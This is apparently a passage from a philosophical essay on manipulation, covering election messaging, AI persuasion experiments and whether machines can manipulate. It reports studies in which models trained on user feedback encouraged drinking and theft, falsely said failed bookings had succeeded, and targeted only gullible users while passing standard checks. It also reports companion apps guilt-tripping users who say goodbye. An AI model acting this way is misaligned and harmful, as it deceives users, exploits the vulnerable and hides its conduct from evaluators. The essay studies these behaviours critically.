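Suppose that 4 million people vote, and that without the message Hart would beat Cole by 3,000 votes. The message reaches 2 million of Hart's supporters, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching to Cole because of it. We would expect 2,000 of them to switch. Each switch takes a vote from Hart and gives one to Cole, so the margin moves by 4,000 and Cole wins by 1,000. If the recipients decide independently, the number who switch will almost certainly fall between 1,850 and 2,150, and Cole needs only 1,501 to win.

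Yet Cole could truthfully tell any one recipient that the message probably made no difference to her vote. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano calls such cases "objective" manipulation. The manipulator takes advantage of flaws in people's reasoning, but aims at a crowd rather than at anyone in particular, and doesn't mind failing with most of them as long as enough respond. Christiano adds that the people manipulated must not be to blame for it, which excludes voters who could easily have avoided being carried away.

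Someone who cares only about results can object to the message if Cole would govern worse than Hart. The message has very little effect on most recipients, but it gives six million people a worse governor. If Cole would govern better, the same reasoning supports sending it.

According to the autonomy explanation, Cole interfered with the decisions of about 2,000 people, though nobody can tell which ones. A defender of this explanation can add that he also wronged the other 1,998,000 by putting them at risk of the same interference, just as a factory that leaks a dangerous chemical wrongs all its neighbours and not only the few who fall ill.

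The case is easier for Kantians and for philosophers who think the wrong lies in the manipulator's attitude. Cole treated every recipient's fear as a means of influencing them, so these philosophers can object on behalf of all 2 million even if nobody switched their vote. The epistemic explanation covers everyone who came to believe that the state was getting more dangerous, however they voted. But these explanations apply equally to 2 million misleading messages about burglar alarms, so if manipulation is worse in an election, they don't account for the difference.

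They also leave out a Hart supporter who never received the message. Nobody deceived her or played on her fears, but she lost her governor because Cole frightened other people. She has a complaint of her own, because the election belonged to her as much as to them, and Cole interfered with how they made the decision together. A child whose father loses the family's savings to a swindler is also harmed through a wrong to someone else, but the child had no share in the father's decision. The supporter's complaint is the best reason to think that mass manipulation is more than many individual wrongs added together.

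### Unequal influence

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that when people use AI and personal data to steer behaviour, the charge of manipulation is more convincing as a complaint about social structures than about how one party treats another. Christiano develops a structural complaint. He thinks democracy rests on political equality, which requires that everyone have one vote and roughly equal "informational power", meaning the ability to understand politics and to get information to others.

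Christiano uses a simple model of two groups to show how this power becomes unequal. Employers, who include lawyers and business owners, learn a lot about law and politics at work, and more from friends in similar jobs. Employees with simple jobs and no union learn much less this way. They may not realise what they are missing, so Christiano doesn't blame them for not looking for it. Richer people also pay for most campaigns, and their interests often differ from those of the people the campaigns reach. Richer people can therefore manipulate others more easily than others can manipulate them, which is a political version of the domination that republicans object to. Christiano recommends better schools in poor areas, stronger unions and a say for workers in running their firms, because people who help to run a workplace have a reason to learn about the laws that affect it.

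This explains why the Hart supporter might object that Cole's backers had more than their share of influence. But rich backers also gain influence by paying for honest messages. And if Hart's campaign had sent an equally effective message full of misleading figures about Cole, neither side would have had an advantage, but the voters would still have reason to complain. So unequal influence can make mass manipulation worse, but it can't be all that is wrong with it.

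Gerrymandering is a purer example of unequal influence. A party redraws electoral districts so that it wins more seats with the same votes. Noggle points out that this changes the outcome without changing anyone's mind, and suggests that it may be better to think of it as a power grab than to group it with frightening advertisements.

### Decisions that don't express the public's judgement

Many people think a democratic government has the right to rule because citizens have authorised it. Noggle argues that manipulation threatens this right, not just the quality of the decisions. He quotes Assef Sharon, who says manipulated opinions "express no independent will". A government that manipulates its voters may be creating the approval that is supposed to justify its rule.

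The danger is real, but this argument can be taken too far. Manipulation doesn't always invalidate a patient's consent, and if every manipulative advertisement invalidated an election, there would probably never have been a valid one. Hart and Cole each had the support of about half the voters, with or without the message. Heavy rain in Hart's strongest towns might also have lost her more than 3,000 votes, but nobody would then conclude that Cole had no right to govern.

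Still, nobody caused the rain in order to win. When voters are almost evenly divided, something small will decide the result, and it matters whether that is chance, a good argument, or a campaign's choice of what to frighten people with. Cole's victory may be valid, but the voters still have a complaint about how he won.

Sometimes a group has no settled judgement for a manipulator to distort. The political scientist William Riker described the chairman of an aviation club who arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the planes he preferred. Different voting procedures would have produced different winners, so Riker thought the chairman might as well choose one that suited him. Riker extends this argument to gerrymandering, but Noggle is less convinced there. Some maps of electoral districts represent voters much more fairly than others, even if no single map is correct.

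James Fishkin proposes more public deliberation as a remedy, because citizens who examine an issue together under good conditions should be harder to manipulate. Sharon replies that people bring manipulated opinions to the discussion, and that the discussion gives manipulators another opportunity.

### Losing trust in shared sources

Christiano also emphasises how little people can find out for themselves. Voters depend on journalists, officials and better-informed friends much as patients depend on doctors. If those sources become unreliable, few voters have the time or training to replace them.

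Manipulation can spread through honest people. A woman who believes Cole's message may repeat it to her sister out of concern. Dowding and Oprea would say that she isn't manipulating anyone, because she believes what she says, but that Cole's campaign is manipulating her sister through her. If the sister later learns how misleading the figure was, she may trust her own family less about politics, and perhaps the newspapers too. Noggle discusses William Gorton's worry that campaigns can now tailor messages to such small groups that reporters and fact-checkers don't notice them. Nobody then corrects the message for the people who received it.

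Many of the people who lose a reliable source were never manipulated themselves. But a loss of trust is not always bad, since some sources deserve less trust than they get. Complaints about manipulation can also do damage. Noggle notes that accusations of "fake news" may drive people towards more partisan outlets.

### What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

Talking to voters one at a time has always been expensive for campaigns, but AI systems can now do it cheaply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested how persuasive models were on political issues in the UK. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues list its sample as 76,977 people and its effect as about 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Conversations moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a static message from the same model. For one of the models,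 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of conversation remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from speed. When the researchers made an AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

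Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who gave their opinions on the same issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

AI can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures.

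We can't tell from these figures how many votes a campaign could change. Agreeing more strongly with a policy is different from switching candidates, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Campaigns would have to hold voters' attention without paying them, while their opponents tried to do the same. But Cole needed to change fewer than one vote in a thousand.

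Hackenburg and colleagues also consider who would gain from this. Influence could shift to whoever can afford the best systems, as Christiano would fear. Even if both sides had the same systems, the companies that build them could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

### Persuasion is not yet manipulation

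People who change their minds in an experiment may have heard a good argument, so the change alone doesn't show that anyone manipulated them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the use of manipulative tactics separately from their effects. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a Google model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them or make things up. A third group read cards arguing for one side.

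In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent otherwise. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards, but neither was significantly more persuasive than the other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, though those that vilified other groups were more likely to. So how much people change their minds is a poor measure of how much someone has manipulated them. By Dowding and Oprea's honesty condition, even the version not told to manipulate was probably manipulative, because it had a goal that participants didn't know about.

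Hackenburg and colleagues' findings about accuracy are more worrying. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants whose partners made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. This doesn't show that the AI systems manipulated anyone, but a campaign that knowingly used an inaccurate system would break the honesty condition, and few voters would notice.

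Bengio and colleagues warn that manipulative AI content could erode public trust in sources of information, but they don't claim that this has already happened. They describe real attempts to influence people with AI, but little evidence that such content is widespread or more effective than what people write themselves. Only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. When AI companies investigated covert campaigns that used their systems, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Experiments on single conversations can't settle whether AI content erodes public trust, since someone whose opinion of a policy didn't change after talking to a chatbot may still trust the next newspaper she reads a little less.

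## Can machines manipulate, and is it worse when they do?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI systems what to argue for. Software can also arrive at a manipulative tactic that nobody asked for. Suppose Owen sells recipe boxes by subscription. He buys a program that writes new versions of his cancellation page, shows each version to a random group of customers, and keeps whichever one loses the fewest customers. The original page had a single button, and 90 per cent of the people who opened it cancelled. Several hundred versions later, only 60 per cent do. The page now mentions the farmers who will lose an order next week, and customers have to get through four screens to find the button. Owen is pleased to see the percentage falling, but he has never read the new page.

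Priya opens the page to cancel, feels guilty about the farmers, and pays £40 for another month. If an employee had mentioned the farmers to make her feel guilty, most people would say he manipulated her. Owen's program is not far from real tools. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses tools that test web designs against each other and automatically install the winner, even if it wins by making a service tiresome to cancel.

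### Who or what manipulated Priya?

One answer is that the program didn't manipulate Priya, because manipulation requires intention. Marcia Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you didn't mean to and hadn't realised. Owen may still have manipulated Priya, depending on which intention manipulation requires. On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator must be trying to move her feelings away from what he thinks they should be, and Owen wasn't thinking about her feelings at all. On Baron's account, it is enough that he wants customers to stay and is reckless about how he gets them to. A drawback of Noggle's stricter requirement is that it implies Priya went through a guilt trip without anyone manipulating her, and that a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by never reading its own pages.

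Other philosophers drop the requirement. Jessica Pepp and three colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, start from definitions that mention only the effect on the target, such as false beliefs or misplaced emotions. These definitions cover too much. Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a thin streak of mud for one and is frightened. The mud has given her a false belief and a misplaced fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that an influence is manipulation only if the feature that produces it is there partly *because* it tends to influence people in that way. This rules out the mud, which would be on the pavement whether or not it frightened anyone. It doesn't rule out the farmers on Owen's page, who are mentioned there because mentioning them keeps customers.

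This condition excludes the mud, but the account is still broad. Evolution also keeps features because of their effects, so a puppy whose eyes get it extra food might count as a manipulator. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which also doesn't require intention, concedes that its definition may be too broad. The account also makes it harder to explain why manipulation is wrong, because if a thing with no mind can manipulate, the wrong can't always lie in the manipulator's attitude.

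Perhaps people are only speaking loosely when they call a machine manipulative. A detective may say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without attributing thoughts to the scene. Sven Nyholm similarly allows that we might speak *as if* AI systems manipulate people. Pepp and colleagues think such talk could help us predict what a program will do, criticise its developers or regulate it. But this doesn't answer Priya's question, because if a machine doesn't literally manipulate people, what it does may not literally be a wrong.

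Pepp and colleagues prefer to choose whichever concept of manipulation is most useful. A concept that doesn't require intention would pick out systems that repeatedly influence people in bad ways, and a regulator who used it wouldn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. This is a sensible way to write laws. But customs officers may find it useful to class tomatoes as vegetables even though they are botanically fruits, and a definition of manipulation could likewise be useful without showing that Priya has the same complaint as Othello.

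Klenk answers that machines manipulate when their influence is indifferent to people's reasons. A program can't care about anything, so he suggests looking at a feature's function. A "watch next" button functions to keep people watching, not to show them why they should, so on his account it is manipulative. One difficulty is that a rock is also indifferent to people's reasons. As Pepp and colleagues observe, a lack of concern counts as *insufficient* concern only in something that ought to have more. Another difficulty, which Klenk acknowledges, is that every generative AI system might count as manipulative. He proposes comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. But if the winning cancellation page had been an honest list of prices, it would probably pass this test, even though the program would have selected it in the same way.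 The test therefore seems to assess the page's content rather than indifference.

Klenk can add that calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (Klenk 2024) describes a company that explains its credit-rating algorithm to meet legal demands and win customers' trust, but doesn't design the explanation to show them why the algorithm deserves that trust. Klenk counts the explanation as manipulative but allows that such explanations may be permissible, since they may still inform people well.

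Finally, we could blame Owen's carelessness instead of asking about the program. He chose the target, switched the program on and didn't check what it did. This gives Priya somebody to complain to, which the other answers often don't. But it doesn't cover cases where a careful designer's system arrives at the tactic anyway.

### Language models that learned to manipulate

Machines can manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies have usually improved these models with ratings from paid annotators, but customers' ratings are free. The researchers took a small model that already behaved safely and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, that rated its replies. They trained it to produce more replies like the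 best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiments used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drinking or theft, and rewarded it for taking their side. In the second, the model tried to book a flight or a restaurant, the booking tool failed, and users reacted badly if they heard about the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth they asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist was encouraging people to drink and steal. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to put people off the trip by mentioning the weather. The model asked about harmful choices left out their drawbacks, and the model asked about politics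 agreed with users however extreme they were.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for people in therapy. So the researchers gave the model notes on each user and made only a few users gullible or overdependent. Even when just 2 per cent of users would reward it for encouraging a bad habit, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and encourage only them, while treating everyone else normally. This happened even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

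The researchers also tried to prevent this. They mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, but this helped little. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and abusive language, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the therapist scored the same as before training.

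A designer who had taken these precautions would not have been indifferent to users, but some users would still have received manipulative replies. The study also gives Pepp and colleagues a clear example of a tactic that exists because it works on people. It doesn't show how common such behaviour is in products people use. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers admit parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They also chose the figure of 2 per cent themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how many real people are susceptible.

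Research with real people has found milder versions of the same problem. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained to attract "Love" reactions began saying goodbye affectionately at odd moments, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that such signals are unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Its developers now use the signals only to help rank possible replies.

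*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. Flattery also made people trust the models more, which shows that users reward it. But flattering users is very different from singling out the most gullible 2 per cent of customers.

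### Is it worse when a machine does it?

Owen's page can reach all his customers. If it costs 10,000 of them £40 each, it does far more harm than one employee could do by telephone. For someone who judges manipulation by its results, this is a good argument that the page's manipulation is worse, but the 9,999 other people with the same complaint don't make Priya's own any stronger.

Machines may also know more about their targets. Jongepier and Klenk call personalisation an "aggravating factor" and compare it to gaslighting, which works so well partly because the gaslighter knows his victim's weak points. The argument assumes that manipulation is wrong because it damages the target's autonomy or her grasp of the truth, which a better-informed manipulator is more likely to do. The danger of personalisation is easy to exaggerate. The head of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, boasted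 of having a psychological model of every adult in the United States, but researchers have found the effects of such profiling hard to measure. Detailed profiles may not be necessary, though, since the chatbot therapist needed only a few lines of notes.

A machine doesn't get tired. A teenager who nags for a phone has to stop to sleep and go to school, while a program can send reminders for years. If nagging is wrong because it wears down the target's will, and so her autonomy, a tireless nagger is worse. The difference in effort also bears on fair terms, which Greenspan thinks manipulators violate. Nagging takes a person some effort, so a parent can learn from it how much the teenager wants the phone. A program's thousandth reminder takes no effort, so the recipient learns nothing from it.

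The woman who carried her friend's boxes could make him feel guilty next month, or stop speaking to him, but nobody can make a cancellation page feel guilty. This complaint also depends on the idea of fair terms, under which each side is open to the other's influence. But Owen is vulnerable even if his program isn't, which weakens the complaint. Priya could shame him in public, and his other customers could leave. The complaint is more convincing when the owner is a company that customers can't easily reach or do without.

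If a few companies build the systems that millions of people consult, a republican will object to that power even if the companies never use it to manipulate anyone. This objection is about who controls the machines, so it would apply even to a perfectly honest chatbot from one of those companies, but not to a chatbot that a hairdresser had built for her own salon.

On the other hand, unlike Iago, who despised Othello, a program despises nobody. If manipulation is wrong because it expresses contempt or a willingness to use people, the page can't insult Priya. The study by Williams and colleagues complicates this slightly. They let the trained therapist model reason privately before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive him for his own good. Taken literally, this sounds more like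 Irving than Iago. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces its replies, so it is poor evidence of kindness or malice.

Manipulation can also be harder on the target when there is no villain. Othello eventually learns who deceived him, but Jongepier and Klenk suggest that people manipulated online typically feel confused, powerless or tired because they can't tell who is responsible.

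A more practical argument is that we can inspect and correct machines. We can run a model 10,000 times to see what it says, which nobody could do with Iago. Google released some of Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation tests when it launched its Gemini 3 Pro model, and OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering, as *Position* (2026) recounts. This argument is about preventing future harm, so it will appeal most to people who judge by results. It doesn't help Priya, who has already paid. It also depends on somebody checking the right conversations. Williams and colleagues think the best way to catch the therapist would be to check its replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on, which only the company that trained it can do. The public would then have to rely on the company, and republicans would object to that too.

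The last argument is that Priya loses the same £40 and feels the same guilt whether a page or an employee is responsible. This argument works if only the effect on the target matters, as it does on the simplest versions of the appeals to harm, autonomy and knowledge. But the tourist who was misdirected by two strangers had more reason to resent the one who did it on purpose. For the same reason, I think a single guilt trip from Owen's page wrongs Priya less than one from an employee who meant it. The practice may still be worse than anything the employee could do, because the program can keep finding the customers least able to resist, at almost no cost to Owen.

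### Who wrongs the user when nobody intended the tactic?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that we can't rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Owen's lack of intention isn't much of a defence, because he rewarded a program for keeping customers by any means and could have read the page in a minute. He wrongs Priya through carelessness. If he reads the page and leaves it up because it works, he is guilt-tripping her himself, just as the employee would have been.

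A large company is harder to judge, because one person may choose the target, another may run the training and a third may approve the release. In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems designed to hold people's attention may not be traceable to any one person's intentions, and is more like collective action. They also warn against making the technology a scapegoat. We can accept both points and still hold the company answerable, since it decided what the system was rewarded for and keeps the money the system makes.

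*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people discussing ChatGPT's flattery variously blame a side effect of training, a business decision and users' own behaviour. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may well help to produce the next one, but she is only saying that she liked it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that users can't tell an honest mistake from flattery, so it is unfair to leave them to catch the errors.

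The hardest case is a company that takes every reasonable precaution and still releases a model that lies to a customer about a booking. The lie has harmed her autonomy and her grasp of the facts, but perhaps nobody has wronged her yet. The company would wrong her if it found out and didn't tell her, or if it kept her money, much as Dr Lowe would wrong Grace if he discovered her mistake about the drug and gave her another dose. The company would also find it harder to plead ignorance a second time. Since Williams and colleagues published their results, a company that trains a model on its customers' approval has had good reason to check how the model wins it.

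## Which AI behaviours does each explanation condemn?

A company checking its model for manipulation first has to decide what to look for. Klenk points out that designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will examine quite different replies from those who think of it as social pressure. Their view of why manipulation is wrong also matters, because a company that cares only about harm might keep a tactic that another company would remove as disrespectful.

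### Six behaviours

Suppose AI systems do the following things.

1. A writer shows a chatbot a weak short story, and it tells him the story is ready to publish.
2. A lonely woman says goodbye to a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. It answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"
3. A saver asks an assistant, which she takes to be neutral, whether to put money into a fund. Everything it tells her is true, but it leaves out every fact that counts against the fund. The fund happens to suit her.
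4. A hospital's chatbot is warm and encouraging to a stroke patient. She keeps taking her tablets, which help her, partly because she doesn't want to disappoint it.
5. A woman asks a fitness app to bully her into exercising. It calls her lazy until she goes for a run, and she can switch this off whenever she likes.
6. A watch tells an office worker to stand up. In one version, the maker wants to improve her health. In the other, an insurer pays for the prompts because it wants more customers to meet an activity target, and she doesn't know this. The message and the timing are the same.

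In the table, "yes" means the explanation identifies something wrong with the behaviour, though other considerations might outweigh it. "Depends" means the answer could change with a fact I have left out, or with the version of the explanation one accepts. In the harm column, I judge each act by its own results. The attitude column is about the people behind the system, since software may not have attitudes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for a system's intention in, among other places, its designers' aims, the product's purpose and the effects the designers could have foreseen.

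| | Respect | Autonomy | Harm | Knowledge | Attitude | Power | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering a weak story | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Answering a goodbye with guilt | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Giving one-sided facts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Using warmth to keep a patient on treatment | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
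| Bullying on request | No | No | Depends | No | No | No | No |
| Prompting her to stand, for her health | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Prompting her to stand, for the insurer | Depends | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |

Philosophers who accept the same explanation could disagree about some of these verdicts. The explanations differ most on the goodbye, the one-sided facts and the insurer's prompt. Almost every verdict on the warm chatbot depends on something I have left out.

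### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps often answer goodbyes with something like the plea in the second example. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers classified each reply by hand.

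On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative, from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. In these replies, the chatbot said the user was leaving too soon, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness, gave no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the real apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

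| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

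People's ratings of their own feelings suggested that neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed for the unfinished remark, and anger helped to explain why the manipulative replies got more messages out of them. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt not to matter, because people usually feel it towards someone they are close to, and 15 minutes may be too short to become that close. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react differently.

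The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Many stayed out of politeness. When the chatbot "grabbed" one person, they suggested talking again after eight that evening.

These results support the autonomy column, since people were still in the chat saying that they had decided to leave. Someone who judges by results may think that an extra half a minute hardly matters, though she should want to know what happens to a lonely user who gets the plea every night. Under the knowledge and rights explanations, the verdict depends on whether the user believes that the app needs her. The participant who told it "you're going to stop existing lol" obviously didn't. A user who does believe it has a false belief about someone else's suffering, and can complain that the app lied to her.

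In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the grab. It was 43 after the unfinished remark, although people rated that remark as more manipulative than the neutral reply. So a company that watched only for cancellations might remove the plea and keep the unfinished remark, which was the tactic that worked best.

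### The facts that decide the other disputed cases

Everyone except those who judge by results objects to the assistant that gave the saver one-sided facts. Almost all of them care most about what she thought she was getting. A barrister's closing speech also leaves out the other side's best points, but the jury knows this and will hear from the other side. If the assistant had said that it was making the case for the fund, the saver could have looked for the case against it, and most of the objections would disappear. An objection based on results depends instead on whether the fund suits her, and an assistant that openly argued for a terrible fund might do her a great deal of harm with very little manipulation.

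With the stroke patient, I would ask whether the chatbot would be just as warm if she told it that she wanted to stop the treatment because the side effects were making her miserable. If it stays friendly and helps her to ask her doctor about other drugs, its warmth has made the treatment easier to bear without making it harder to refuse. It would be hard to say that the hospital had disrespected her or damaged her autonomy, even if she still felt a little reluctant to disappoint the chatbot. If it sounds sad or cold, the hospital is using her affection to make stopping unpleasant, much like the physician who lets a patient see that he will be upset. The power explanation applies here too, because she is ill and depends on the hospital, and she can't make the chatbot feel guilty in return. But unless the chatbot claims to have feelings, it is hard to name a separate right that the hospital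 has infringed.

The insurer's prompt is close to real practice. New Humanist (2019) reported that the US insurer John Hancock would offer only life policies that include monitoring of health and fitness data from wearable devices. In my example, the office worker gets the same message that a watch maker who cared about her health would send. It reminds her of a reason she already has, and she decides for herself whether to stand. On Renzo's version of the respect explanation, nobody has interfered with her reasoning. Kleingeld could object that the insurer is using her, without her consent, to meet a target.

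The insurer's motive, like the marketer's interest in sales, shouldn't be enough to make an accurate message wrong unless it affects what happens to the office worker. We can test this with a case where her health and the target conflict. Suppose she sprains her ankle. A watch programmed for her health would stop prompting her to stand, but one programmed to meet the target might continue. If both would stop, the motive makes little difference to her, and her remaining complaint is that nobody told her about the insurer. If the insurer can also raise her premium when she sits too long, the prompt is closer to a threat. Whether it infringes a right probably depends on whether she agreed to share her data.

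### Counting manipulative tactics

The evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues covers both a model's tactics and their results, so it is useful for comparing what different measurements can find. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulation always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. It also causes "outcome harm" if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

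The participants were 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. To measure process harm, the researchers had a language model count the replies that contained any of eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- vilifying other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making them doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

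They checked this judge against human ratings, and used its counts only for the conversations about public policy.

To measure outcomes, the researchers asked participants to rate their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They then gave participants chances to act on those views, such as by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign, invest in a fund or try a food supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

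The results varied considerably by subject and country. In finance, both versions of the model changed more minds than the written cards did, and got more people to invest their bonus. In health, the version told to manipulate changed the most minds, while the version with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards. People in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers conclude that testing a model in one subject or country isn't enough.

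The count of tactics fits the respect explanation best, and the autonomy and knowledge explanations to some extent. The other measure is meant to stand in for harm, but it records persuasion. If the model persuades one person to choose the supplement that is better for him and another to choose the worse one, both count equally. This was reasonable, because doing participants real harm would have been unethical.

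A test of outcomes alone would have rated the two versions of the model in the policy conversations about the same, although one used the tactics far more often. It would also miss manipulation that fails, as Iago's might have, or that leaves a patient better off. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems has a similar limit, because it applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

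Counting tactics also leaves gaps, because the eight tactics probably cover only two of my six behaviours, the plea on the companion app and the bullying. Flattery, one-sided facts, warmth and a hidden sponsor aren't on the list. The bullying is, but it is also the one case of pressure that almost every explanation permits. Klenk doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

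*Reaching the last mile?* (2026) offers principles for distinguishing nudges from manipulation in chatbots that support patients. One is that a nudge should serve the user's own goals, and another is that it must not exploit guilt or fear. The paper classes "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family" as manipulation. But if a user had asked her app for such remarks, the app would be using guilt to serve her own goal, and the two principles would conflict. What she asked for and whether she can stop the remarks seem to matter more than the wording.

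### What a developer would measure

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that organisations can't measure whether an AI agent complies with the rules unless they first say when its behaviour becomes harmful. The seven explanations differ on when that happens, so they lead to different measurements. Suppose the maker of the companion app wants to know whether the app's replies to goodbyes are manipulative.

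If the worry is disrespect, the developer could count how often the chatbot keeps trying to make a user stay after she has clearly said she is leaving. De Freitas and colleagues measured something close to this. The count doesn't require evidence that anybody stayed, so it also includes failed attempts.

If the worry is autonomy, the developer needs to know whether users are acting on their own judgement. She could ask them the next day whether they were glad they stayed, or tell them about the tactic and see whether it still works. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. Among those who saw labels identifying its manipulative tactics and the incentives behind them, beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards that goal. This suggests that much of the influence depended on people not noticing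 it. But the labels also made people think the model was less reliable and less well-intentioned, and this might lead them to reject good advice too, so the developer should try similar labels on an honest chatbot. The method is less useful for nagging, which people can already see.

To measure harm, she would have to follow users for months and compare, say, their sleep, spending and friendships with those of similar users whose chatbot simply says goodbye. Extra time on the app is a poor measure of harm, because a pleasant conversation may do a lonely person good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) imagines a fitness assistant, trained to maximise engagement, that conceals the risks of too much exercise until its users injure themselves. Judged by engagement alone, that assistant would look successful until the injuries occurred.

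Knowledge is easier to test, because the developer can ask users what they believe after the conversation and compare their answers with the facts. It can ask the companion's users whether the companion suffers when they log off, and whether it really had one more thing to say. The saver's assistant made only true statements, so checking them one by one would find nothing wrong. The developer would have to ask the saver to name the fund's main risks.

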